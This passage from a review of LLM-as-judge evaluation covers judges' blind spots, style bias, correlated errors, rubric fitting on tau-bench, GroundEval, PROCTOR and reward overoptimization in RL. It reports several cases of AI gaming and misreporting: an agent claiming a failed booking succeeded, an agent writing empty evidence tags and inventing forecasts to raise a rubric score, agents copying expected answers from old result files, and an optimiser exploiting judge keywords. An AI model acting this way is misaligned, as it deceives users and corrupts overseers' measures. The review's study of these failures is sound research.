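More knowledge would have helped GPT-4o with the accounting questions. In other cases no amount of knowledge is enough, because whether the answer is right depends on something the judge has not seen.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked the errors. The question was how much it costs, on average, to build a second storey onto a house. The system found three passages but replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

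Suppose a system gives exactly this reply 100 times, and the passages contain no price in 70 cases but do in the other 30. A judge given only the reply cannot tell the cases apart. The best it can do is pass all 100, which makes it right 70% of the time with a false-pass rate of 100%. The general version of this limit is the data-processing inequality in information theory, under which no processing of a text can recover information that the text does not carry. The judge may have some information about building costs, but this is a poor guide to what three particular passages contain.

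Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, each with and without the source material. One of their measures was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag. Random guessing would score about 0.5. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking text against sources, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

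A correct reference answer cannot always replace the source. On news summarisation, a judge given only a reference summary scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it scored with neither the summary nor the article. Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Unlike an accounting question with one right answer, an article has many acceptable summaries, so a judge that compares one summary with another is likely to mistake differences for errors.

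Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of the recall (the share of real errors found) it had with the full source. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In another test, numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88.

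The missing material matters more once a system acts on the verdicts. In one experiment, a model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the task instructions, and the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise without any feedback, the share reached 87%. Hiding the whole task from the judge is an unusually harsh condition, but in an exploratory run, a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed constraints did nearly as much damage.

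The theory behind the experiments had weaker support than these comparisons. Kumar and colleagues, of the company Hosho, wrote down 83 testable claims in advance. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the standard they had set. Their advice on what to show a judge therefore rests on the measured effects, which other groups have not yet replicated.

### Fluency as a clue

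A judge that cannot check an answer may still do better than chance by judging how it is written. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and that 48 of the correct answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones are polished. A judge that passes only the polished answers is right 72 times, and three quarters of the answers it passes are correct. Now suppose, as an example of causal Goodhart, that a developer instructs the model to polish every answer, which makes none of the wrong ones right. The judge then passes all 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and its false-pass rate rises from 40% to 100%.

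In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined how much weight judges give to style, using Arena-Hard-Auto, the automatic benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. They asked the judge to score style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately, and to give an overall preference. Across the models they tested, the overall score correlated almost perfectly with style (0.999), less closely with correctness (0.88) and hardly at all with conciseness (0.11). A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model ranked above GPT-4, apparently because its answers were long, didactic and blandly polite.

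These are all one judge's opinions of the same text, so a judge that liked an answer overall might have given it better marks for style. Feuer and colleagues therefore also altered the answers. For one version, they changed one important fact by hand in each of the top model's answers, for instance by turning "always" into "never". For the others, they told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers in a different manner but leave the facts alone. The table shows how much of its score the model lost.

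| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because a sarcastic rewrite changes every sentence while a factual error may change one word. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small model from 2024 and may also have missed some errors because it lacked the relevant knowledge. Still, a benchmark that deducts 13% for a serious error in every answer and 63% for brevity gives developers a strong reason to work on style.

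Judges' preferences carried some information about correctness in Feuer and colleagues' data, although the researchers conclude that these preferences do not correlate with concrete measures such as world knowledge. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM had a much stronger correlation with each other, at 0.94, but correlations among eight strong models are likely to understate the relationship across models of all levels. Some correlation is to be expected if style is a useful but imperfect clue to correctness.

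Later evidence suggests that at least one surface bias, the preference for longer answers, has become smaller. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured it at less than 0.011 under a single pairwise rubric. Two judges in commercial use had a bias of more than 0.10 towards answers in a particular position. The length result is encouraging, but it could change under another rubric, and it does not cover confidence or layout.

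Experiments of this kind also depend on knowing which answers are wrong. Researchers often have a language model write the false answers, and *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) warns that nobody can check such answers mechanically. Some "wrong" answers may be correct, or may differ from the correct ones in style as well as content. Editing facts by hand, as Feuer and colleagues did, is slower but avoids much of this problem.

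### Familiar text

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews earlier research reporting that judges recognise and favour their own writing. Later work linked this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to whether the same family of models wrote it. A judge could therefore favour an answer from another model family if its phrasing is easy for the judge to predict.

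In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, judges on average passed more wrong answers when the answers were their own. The gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one. The judges may have been repeating their own mistakes rather than favoring their own writing. A model that gets the cost of a lease wrong will give the wrong amount when answering and accept it when judging. It would accept the same mistake from another model, whatever the style.

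Human-written references help to separate the two explanations because they supply much of what the judge doesn't know. They reduced the gap but didn't remove it. The remaining gap is better evidence of a preference for familiar text, although Lee and colleagues' judges also relied on their prior beliefs when a reference contradicted them. A cleaner test would have the judge grade wrong answers that all contain the same mistake, some written by the judge and some by another model.

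*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference among judges that had reference answers. These judges also accurately graded answers to questions they had answered incorrectly, as Krumdick and colleagues' judges did. Both results suggest that a verified reference is a better defence than an instruction to be impartial.

### Why judges agree with one another

Developers sometimes use several judges and treat their agreement as a sign that the verdict is right. If three judges each pass 30% of wrong answers and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will pass only 21.6%. If they all pass the same wrong answers because they respond to the same surface cue, the majority will still pass 30%, and the judges will appear highly consistent.

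Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that much of the agreement among judges is of the second sort. In their example, a model wrote an investor pitch for a private tutoring company in China that forecast 300% annual growth in after-school tutoring revenue. China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, with praise for its formatting and professional tone but no mention of the ban.

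Song and colleagues had three judges, one of them GPT-5.1, score 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks at 11 settings of the judges' randomness, for 105,600 evaluations in all. The judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of about 0.99, but on individual answers the correlation was only 0.72. Averaging over 100 tasks smooths out disagreements, and the models ranged from barely coherent to very good, so even crude cues would separate them. Training that rewards individual answers does not benefit from this averaging.

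The researchers then asked each judge to set out relevant knowledge and its own likely biases before writing a rubric and scoring the answer. Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9 and praised the pitch's handling of the policy. Across one model's answers, average agreement between judges fell from 0.643 to 0.426. Song and colleagues infer that the earlier agreement came largely from shared surface cues.

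The inference is plausible but indirect. The new procedure added knowledge but also let each judge write its own rubric, and judges with different rubrics will disagree even if they all attend to substance. The study shows how much rubrics matter, since giving independent judges the same five headings restored 62% of the total agreement. Song and colleagues reply that random noise would not explain why agreement rose in education and academic writing. They also found that judges agreed less about better models' answers, but good answers differ less in quality, which by itself lowers a correlation, and the judges agreed just as poorly about the weakest model. None of these analyses had independent labels showing which answers were good.

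*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses labeled data and reaches a similar conclusion. It examined 92 errors that a cheaper scoring model made on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. The median of the three judges did not beat the most accurate single judge on any dataset, and on one it was 12.8 points worse. Choosing the best judge after seeing the results biases the comparison in that judge's favor, but a panel with independent errors should still have come closer.

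Panels can still be useful. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, combining three judges with reference answers raised agreement with people to a kappa of 0.79. The references gave those judges a basis for agreement other than style.

### Agreement with human graders

The case for LLM judges rests mostly on how well they agree with people, and some of the evidence is strong. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between human graders, and the judges it classed as human-like scored between 0.781 and 0.816. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts marked 135 examples on three criteria. The LLM judges' kappa with the experts' combined marks was between 0.77 and 0.84, within the range of the experts' agreement with one another on each criterion.

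Judging can be harder in specialist subjects. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that a judge agreed with experts on the better of two answers 60% of the time in mental health and 64% in dietetics, while the experts agreed with one another 72% and 75% of the time. That judge is now old, and *LEXam* (2025) reported a better result in law. Three legal experts marked 50 answers, and the researchers compared each expert's marks, and those of a panel of LLM judges, with the average of the other two experts. The panel came closer to that average than the expert did in all three comparisons. This procedure comes from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, 2025), which found across ten datasets that language models can sometimes replace human annotators.

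A judge can do well on this comparison without recognizing what matters most in an answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave 1 objected that the candidate had left out the decisive legal provision. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave the answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5. They noticed the provision was missing but still treated the reasoning as acceptable. For each examiner, 5.5 is closer to the average of the other two marks than the examiner's own mark is, so a judge that gave 5.5 would beat all three by LEXam's method.

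This is one answer, and two of the three examiners liked it. A judge that gave every answer a middling mark would probably do badly over a whole exam, because LEXam's experts agreed reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.70. The panel's result is therefore evidence that it can mark law exams of that kind, but weaker evidence that it can mark answers in which only one expert has seen a fatal flaw.

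A judge can also have high average agreement and still fail in the ways Krumdick and colleagues found. Suppose a judge can answer 90% of the questions in a test and gives the right verdict 95% of the time on those, but only 60% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, which would satisfy most developers. But this accuracy was measured on answers checked before any selection or training for a high score.

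### What a stronger judge changes

A more capable judge is more likely to solve the problem itself, which addresses one of the four causes. Krumdick and colleagues' judges date from 2024, and newer models can presumably answer many of the questions that GPT-4o could not. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also make better use of references. In Lee and colleagues' test with random replacements, the accuracy of the non-reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B on the science questions fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while that of the reasoning version fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning also helped when the references were correct, raising Qwen's accuracy from 91.7% to 99.2% when the wrong answers were plausible. Model size alone made no consistent difference.

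But the models under evaluation improve as well, and a new frontier model may have no stronger model to judge it. When a model judges its own answers without a reference, it is worst at judging the questions it finds difficult, which are also where most of its wrong answers occur. General ability may not carry over to judging either. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, an educational technology centre in Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then checked the feedback. Most accepted nearly all of it, right or wrong, and a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons did not predict how well it caught bad feedback.

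A judge that can work out the answer has less need to rely on fluency. One that cannot may still rely on it, and the pitch for the tutoring company fooled some of the strongest judges of their time. Those judges may well have been able to recall the ban, since Claude took it into account once the procedure called for relevant knowledge. Ability was not the obstacle in that case, so a prompt that makes the judge check substance before scoring may help more than a better model would.

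A stronger judge will catch more of its own factual mistakes, which should narrow the gap between how it treats its own answers and other models'. There is less reason to expect greater ability to remove a preference for familiar text, so the judge could still favor its own phrasing. A verified reference or a judge from another family is a more direct remedy for that preference.

A stronger judge cannot make up for missing information. In Kumar and colleagues' RAGTruth test, the most capable judge had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-priced judge with the source scored 0.336. The same limit applies to a judge that reads an agent's report of a booking but cannot check the reservation database.

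## Scoring agents by their transcripts

An agent's transcript records the tools the agent called, what each tool returned and what the user replied, as well as the agent's final report. A judge that reads the whole transcript may therefore detect that a booking failed, even if it cannot query the reservation database.

In one test, an airline agent called a booking tool and got the error "payment amount does not add up". The agent then told the customer it had booked the flight. A judge with a general-purpose rubric read the transcript, including the error, and passed it with a score of at least 0.85. The judge had the evidence but gave it too little weight, which is a different failure from never seeing the source.

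*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for RubricForge, a method that rewrites a judge's rubric using known outcomes. The paper calls an ungrounded judge that learns to reward fluency "a Goodharted metric" and proposes measuring its drift by the false-pass rate.

### The database check

The known outcomes come mainly from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, have a language model play the customer from a hidden instruction. The agent gets a document of company rules and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. When the conversation ends, a program works out the reward:

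reward = (database matches the correct final state) × (replies contain the required information)

Each factor is 0 or 1. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent succeeds if its only change to the database is to return the bottle, with the refund going to the right payment method, and if its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The rest of its wording doesn't affect the score.

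The check is still a proxy. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could get full marks even if it broke the company's rules by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that a check on the final state ignores efficiency and the quality of the conversation. An agent can also pass some tasks by doing nothing. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, for example, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones.

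These flaws affect any test of a judge against the database check. A judge may be right to fail an idle agent on a refund task, but the comparison will count its verdict as a false fail.

### Fitting a rubric to known outcomes

Developers often cannot run a database check, because a live system has no annotated correct state to compare with, and testing whether a refund works may mean issuing one. Quinn and colleagues therefore use the check only while they write the rubric. Afterwards, the judge scores the agent from the transcript alone.

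The study divided 173 τ-bench transcripts into three groups that shared no tasks. It used 85 transcripts to revise the rubric, 26 to choose between versions and 62 for the final test. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both agent and judge.

The search starts from a generic rubric in the style of G-Eval, an established method in which people write the criteria by hand. The judge applies the rubric to four training transcripts. The program then gives the transcripts where the judge disagreed with the database check, along with their true outcomes, to a model that rewrites the rubric. This model is instructed to describe visible signs of success or failure and not to mention the reward. The judge applies promising versions to the 26 validation transcripts, and after about 200 verdicts the program selects the version with the highest agreement with the database check.

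The winning rubric requires the agent to authenticate the customer, verify the order, fulfil the request with the customer's explicit confirmation, call tools without errors and communicate clearly. RubricForge is grounded only in that its rubric was fitted to known outcomes, because at test time it receives the same information as the generic judge.

Agreement on the validation transcripts rose from 17 of 26 to 20 of 26. But only four of the 26 were successes, so a judge that failed every transcript would have scored 22. The search optimized agreement, which is itself a proxy, and on this sample the simplest way to raise it was to make the rubric stricter. Keeping the best of six rubrics on so few transcripts also risks regressional Goodhart, since the top score is probably partly luck.

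### Nine false passes against six

The 62 test transcripts contained 10 successes and 52 failures.

| Judge | Successes passed (of 10) | Failures passed (of 52) | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 2 | 9 | 72.6% | 0.500 |
| RubricForge | 2 | 6 | 77.4% | 0.485 |
| Generic rubric plus four labelled examples | 3 | 17 | 61.3% | 0.535 |
| Fail everything | 0 | 0 | 83.9% | 0.500 |

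RubricForge made six false passes (11.5%), compared with nine (17.3%) for the generic judge. This is a reduction of a third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as passing failures about half as often. Each judge also wrongly failed eight of the ten successes.

A judge can lower its false-pass rate by passing fewer transcripts. The generic judge passed 11, and picking 11 at random would have produced 9.2 false passes on average. RubricForge passed eight, for which the random average is 6.7. Both judges made slightly fewer false passes than these averages, but almost all of the difference between them is expected from RubricForge passing three fewer transcripts. A judge that fails everything has a false-pass rate of zero and the highest accuracy in the table, so a false-pass rate means little unless the false fails are reported with it.

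The AUC (area under the curve) supports this reading. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance. RubricForge's AUC was 0.485, so its graded scores separated successes from failures no better than chance.

The two judges disagreed on three transcripts, and RubricForge was right about all three. If each judge were equally likely to be right when they disagree, three disagreements would all favour the same judge a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). McNemar's test formalises this comparison, and Quinn and colleagues report *p* = 0.248, which they call not significant. With only three disagreements, no result could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Reaching it takes at least six disagreements, all favouring the same judge. Quinn and colleagues argue that the test had enough power because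 it detected the gap between RubricForge and the judge with four labelled examples. But that gap was ten correct verdicts, and a test that can detect a large difference may still miss a small one.

The judge with labelled examples was also given known outcomes, as four transcripts with their results, but it passed nearly twice as many failures as the generic judge. This weakens the claim that grounding is what helps. How a judge receives the outcomes seems to matter a good deal, at least for a model this small.

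Quinn and colleagues defend their focus on false passes by arguing that a false pass lets a broken agent ship, while a false fail only leads to a retry. This is reasonable when a judge recognises most successes. But on these counts, a developer who reran the agent until RubricForge passed it would need about eight runs on average, and three out of four accepted runs would be failures. Retries can also do harm, since a second attempt may refund the customer twice if the first refund went through and the judge missed it.

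The second benchmark, WebShop, gives weaker support. In this simulated online shop, an agent looks for a product that fits an instruction, and a program gives the purchase a reward from 0 to 1 based on how well its attributes and price match. Of 47 failures, the generic judge passed 23 and RubricForge passed 22. RubricForge ranked the purchases slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.41 against 0.37. The generic judge's scores were closer to the program's rewards, with an average error of 0.288 against 0.336, and this is the only difference between the judges that Quinn and colleagues report as statistically significant.

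### The reasons behind a verdict

A written rubric should make a verdict easier to explain, because the judge can name the criterion that an agent violated, but that criterion may not match the actual failure. The failed booking went wrong because of a tool error, yet Quinn and colleagues list "Successful Authentication", which concerns whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity. A fuller breakdown adds order verification and request fulfilment but omits the criterion about tool errors.

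They also reran the test with each criterion removed in turn. RubricForge made six false passes with all the criteria, seven without request fulfilment and five without the tool criterion. Removing authentication changed neither the accuracy nor the false-pass rate, so the judge could evidently do as well without the criterion it cited for the booking. The false-pass counts differed from the original by only one transcript each, which is too little to establish which criterion the judge's performance depends on.

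*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026) checked judges' explanations on a larger scale. Open-weight judges flagged steps they considered wrong in transcripts from τ-bench and DA-Code, a benchmark of data-science tasks. Three experienced annotators then reviewed the flags in 225 transcripts. They agreed with the strongest judge about the location of the error about 88% of the time, but accepted its explanation only about 65% of the time. A judge can therefore notice a real error and still describe it incorrectly, as may have happened with the booking. To save time, the annotators reviewed only flagged steps, so the study doesn't estimate how many errors the judges missed.

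Quinn and colleagues attribute RubricForge's advantage to its resistance to fluent narration. Their transcripts came from two agent designs: ReAct, a standard loop that alternates reasoning with tool calls, and RSEA, which they describe as more elaborate and confident. Each design produced eight failures on the airline tasks. They report the largest gain on RSEA's failures, of which the generic judge passed three and RubricForge passed one. But the generic judge passed seven airline failures in all, so it must have passed four of ReAct's, which means it passed the plainer agent's failures at least as often. With only eight failures per design, this doesn't refute their explanation, but it doesn't support the idea that fluency misled the judge.

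### Error at one moment and drift under pressure

The agents in this study produced their transcripts before the judges scored them, and no agent tried to please either judge. The judges' nine and six false passes therefore reflect a bias that was there from the start, not an effect of Goodhart's law. Testing for drift would require selecting or training agents on each judge's score and then measuring the false-pass rate again.

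RubricForge might do better than the generic judge in such a test, since its criteria refer to events in the transcript. But it might also do worse, because an agent could learn to ask for explicit confirmation and describe each step as verified, whether or not the action went through.

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimized an agent against a rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote sections of analysts' reports from cards of audited evidence. The surrounding program wrote short pieces of guidance, called skills, and kept or retired them based on the rubric score. The model's weights stayed fixed. Part of the rubric counted tags that link a statement to its evidence. The score rose by 0.26, but at the peak about 30% of the tags had no figure beside them, because the agent had learned to write the tag in place of the number. It also invented confident forecasts to satisfy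 a criterion about style.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the new reports with the ones from before the optimisation. It preferred the old ones in 88% of the pairs that had a clear winner, but much of that preference came from penalising the raw tags, which the task required. Once Zhang and colleagues explained the format, it preferred the new reports in 51.5% of decided pairs. This suggests that the score rose while overall quality hardly changed.

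Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a program that detects a tag without its figure and rewriting the feedback to ask for both. Empty tags fell to about 1%, the rubric score rose further, and the informed judge preferred the new reports in 77% of decided pairs. The uninformed judge's result barely changed, from 12.2% to 12.6%. All these percentages come from one language model judging another from the same family, so they are weaker evidence than a database check would be.

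A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates the two halves of Campbell's law. They also let the metric evolve, using ten reference examples to constrain it. When they removed the safeguards that tied it to those examples, it ended up passing between 94% and 100% of the reports it graded during training. The metric had become useless for telling good work from bad, but the agent's scores on held-out tasks were as good as before, apparently because the agent still benefited from practice.

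### Checking what the agent looked at

A program can check some parts of a transcript that a judge would have to take on trust. *GroundEval* (Flynt, June 2026) applies this to agents that answer questions from a company's records. It aims to test whether the agent used the right evidence as well as whether it gave the right answer. For example, an agent asked what an employee could have known on 5 March should not rely on a report dated 12 March.

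GroundEval first observes an agent at work and drafts a contract, which lists the records an agent must check and those that are out of bounds. A person reviews the draft. The program then compares each new run with the contract:

score = (*w*₁ × answer score + *w*₂ × trace score) × (1 − *v*)²

The answer score compares the agent's conclusion with the known truth. The trace score measures whether the agent's recorded searches and document requests followed a valid path. The violation rate, *v*, is the share of requests that broke a rule about access or dates. Breaking the rules on half of the requests would cut the overall score to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The weights on the answer and trace scores depend on the type of question. When an agent has to show that something does not exist, the answer counts for 0.3 and the trace for 0.7.

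In the leading example, an agent had to determine whether anyone had created a certain page in the company's Confluence wiki on 2 March. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered no and gave a fluent account of its search, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.9 and described its reasoning as "tight and well-structured", and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. GroundEval gave it an answer score of 0.000, the only one of its scores that Flynt's summary quotes, and a trace score of 0.273, for a total of 0.7 × 0.273, or 0.191.

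The judges had seen only the question and the agent's prose. Their mistake matches what Kumar and colleagues found about judges without source material, and we can't infer from it how the two judges would have done with the trace and the list of required records. The answer was also false, so an ordinary answer key would have caught it. The more distinctive claim is that GroundEval catches correct answers that rest on improper evidence, but the agent got the answer wrong in all three of Flynt's worked examples.

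Flynt describes several limits of the method. The method does not assess style, persuasion or other subjective qualities. It needs a connector for the software the agent runs in, and it cannot see evidence that someone pasted into the prompt, because the agent never requests it. A contract drafted from one run will omit any check that the run did not need, unless the reviewer notices. Beyond these limits, the method does not show whether an agent used the documents it opened, so an agent under pressure to raise its trace score could open every required record and ignore them all.

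The program always gives the same trace the same score, but that score can still be wrong. In another example, the agent made seven requests that broke the access rules, yet the published score after the penalty, 0.230, is what the formula gives before the penalty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored lower on two of the three types of question when it had access to the records than when it had only the question. On questions about cause and effect, its answer score fell from 0.220 to 0.063. Perhaps it searched badly, or perhaps the answer key, whose causes are inferred from rules about linked records, requires answers a sensible reader would not give. All of this evidence comes from 96 questions about an invented company, which Flynt generated with a simulator Flynt also designed, so GroundEval still needs an independent test.

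### Letting a program overrule the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that review contracts and check compliance with company policy. The agents improve themselves by rewriting their own prompts, and LLM judges supply much of the score. Wahi also tried to improve the judge in a related system that rates code quality. Each round changed the judge's prompt and compared its ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, with reference ratings for 54 code directories.

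An early version failed when the model that revised the prompt replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned text that the scoring program could not read, and the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. Since most reference ratings were near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

Six later rounds produced these results.

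| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Cap on scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Cap on scores for subscriptions left open | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

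Only the last change helped noticeably. It had the judge write its reasons before its score, and left the rubric's wording unchanged. Wahi argues that when the score comes first, the judge picks a number and then writes reasons to justify it. Reversing the order lets the judge use the reasons to choose the score. Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 percentage points over round 5, the worst of the six rounds, but the gain over the baseline was three directories.

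This is weak evidence for a general rule. Wahi ran each round once, and engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to match their ratings rated the other 39, so the table mostly measures one model's agreement with another. Wahi acknowledges this and says the most useful next step is to repeat the last round with other model families.

Wahi's main recommendation is to treat the judge as an adviser. In PROCTOR, the system that improves agents, one model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the agent's prompt, and a third, the Teacher, grades the draft. Before the Teacher sees it, a program counts the edits and examples, looks for instructions to open files or run commands, and checks that the prompt still has a valid format. If the draft fails any check, the Teacher cannot approve it. If it passes and the Teacher approves it, PROCTOR applies the change, reruns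 the training cases, and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has dropped.

Over roughly 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals. Six were changes that the Teacher approved but that made the agent worse, one of them cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six are good evidence for measuring a change instead of trusting a judge's opinion of it. Some of the other seven are weaker evidence. Two were drafts that broke a limit on examples that was stricter than the one in the optimiser's instructions. Another was the placeholder incident, which Wahi says only a human audit caught.

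As another safeguard, Wahi now plants an impossible case in each test set and treats a perfect score as a sign of cheating. The idea came from an accident, when some agents scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contracts by copying the expected answers from old result files in their working folder. One of the 47 cases was faulty and required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, so no agent could have scored 100% honestly. After Wahi deleted the files and took away the agents' file tools, the score was 68.1%, though losing the tools may account for part of the drop.

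These checks cannot replace the judge where correctness depends on meaning. For free-form contract work, an LLM judge still decides whether each case passes, so the pass rate PROCTOR uses to accept or reverse a change depends on that judge. In one run, the optimiser detected that the judge favoured certain keywords and made the agent begin every explanation with them. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Such a change can satisfy every mechanical rule and raise the pass rate.

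Where human labels do exist, a program will score against them even when they are wrong. A fault in Wahi's data pipeline had marked some contracts as compliant although the reviewers' comments described violations. One of these contracts lacked legally required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the system counted its report as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

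## Training a model against an LLM judge

The optimiser in Wahi's system changed only the agent's prompt. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, and a judge can score more than a million answers in a long run. This gives the model many more chances to find answers that the judge overrates. Several experiments from 2026 tracked gold scores during such runs.

### Learning from a group of answers

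All of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight, and the judge scores them. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

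The advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the others in its group. Suppose a judge marks eight answers as pass or fail. If only one passes, it gets an advantage of 2.47 and each of the others gets −0.35. If six pass, each passing answer gets 0.54. An undeserved pass therefore has the most influence when the other answers in the group fail.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If four answers score 8.9 and four score 9.0, their advantages are the same as if four had scored 2 and four had scored 7. Even when nearly every answer has a high score, training reinforces whatever earns an extra tenth of a point.

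### Judges trained to imitate a stronger judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, adapts the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to LLM judges. The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate the gold judge.

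Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their thinking first, and the researchers trained them in two stages. In the first stage, called distillation, the judge learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded it for getting close to the gold score:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold score)² / 81

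A judge that was three points off still got 0.89, while an unusable reply got −1. The second stage helped mainly by reducing the share of badly formatted replies from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The researchers then used each judge to train small chat models for up to 1,200 steps, starting from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. During training, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the chat models' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

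With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their gold scores rose and then fell, much like the 2022 curves. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the fall. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried with the 14B judge. Gold scores still fell when that judge was given a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold judge.

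Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges did much better. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, along with the training judge's scores.

The table compares these results with how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement, correcting for chance as kappa does but penalizing small disagreements less than large ones.

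| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 0.851 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 0.860 | Fell |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 0.799 | Fell |
| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens | 0.860 | Better, but below the two judges in the last rows |
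| 4B, distilled, full reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled, full reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 0.893 | Kept rising |

Agreement on the fixed set poorly predicted whether gold scores would rise or fall in training. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but gold scores fell for policies trained against it, while they kept rising for policies trained against the 4B judge distilled with full reasoning, which had lower agreement. With a 1.7B judge distilled the same way, gold scores still fell, though less severely than with the 1.7B judge that gave only a score.

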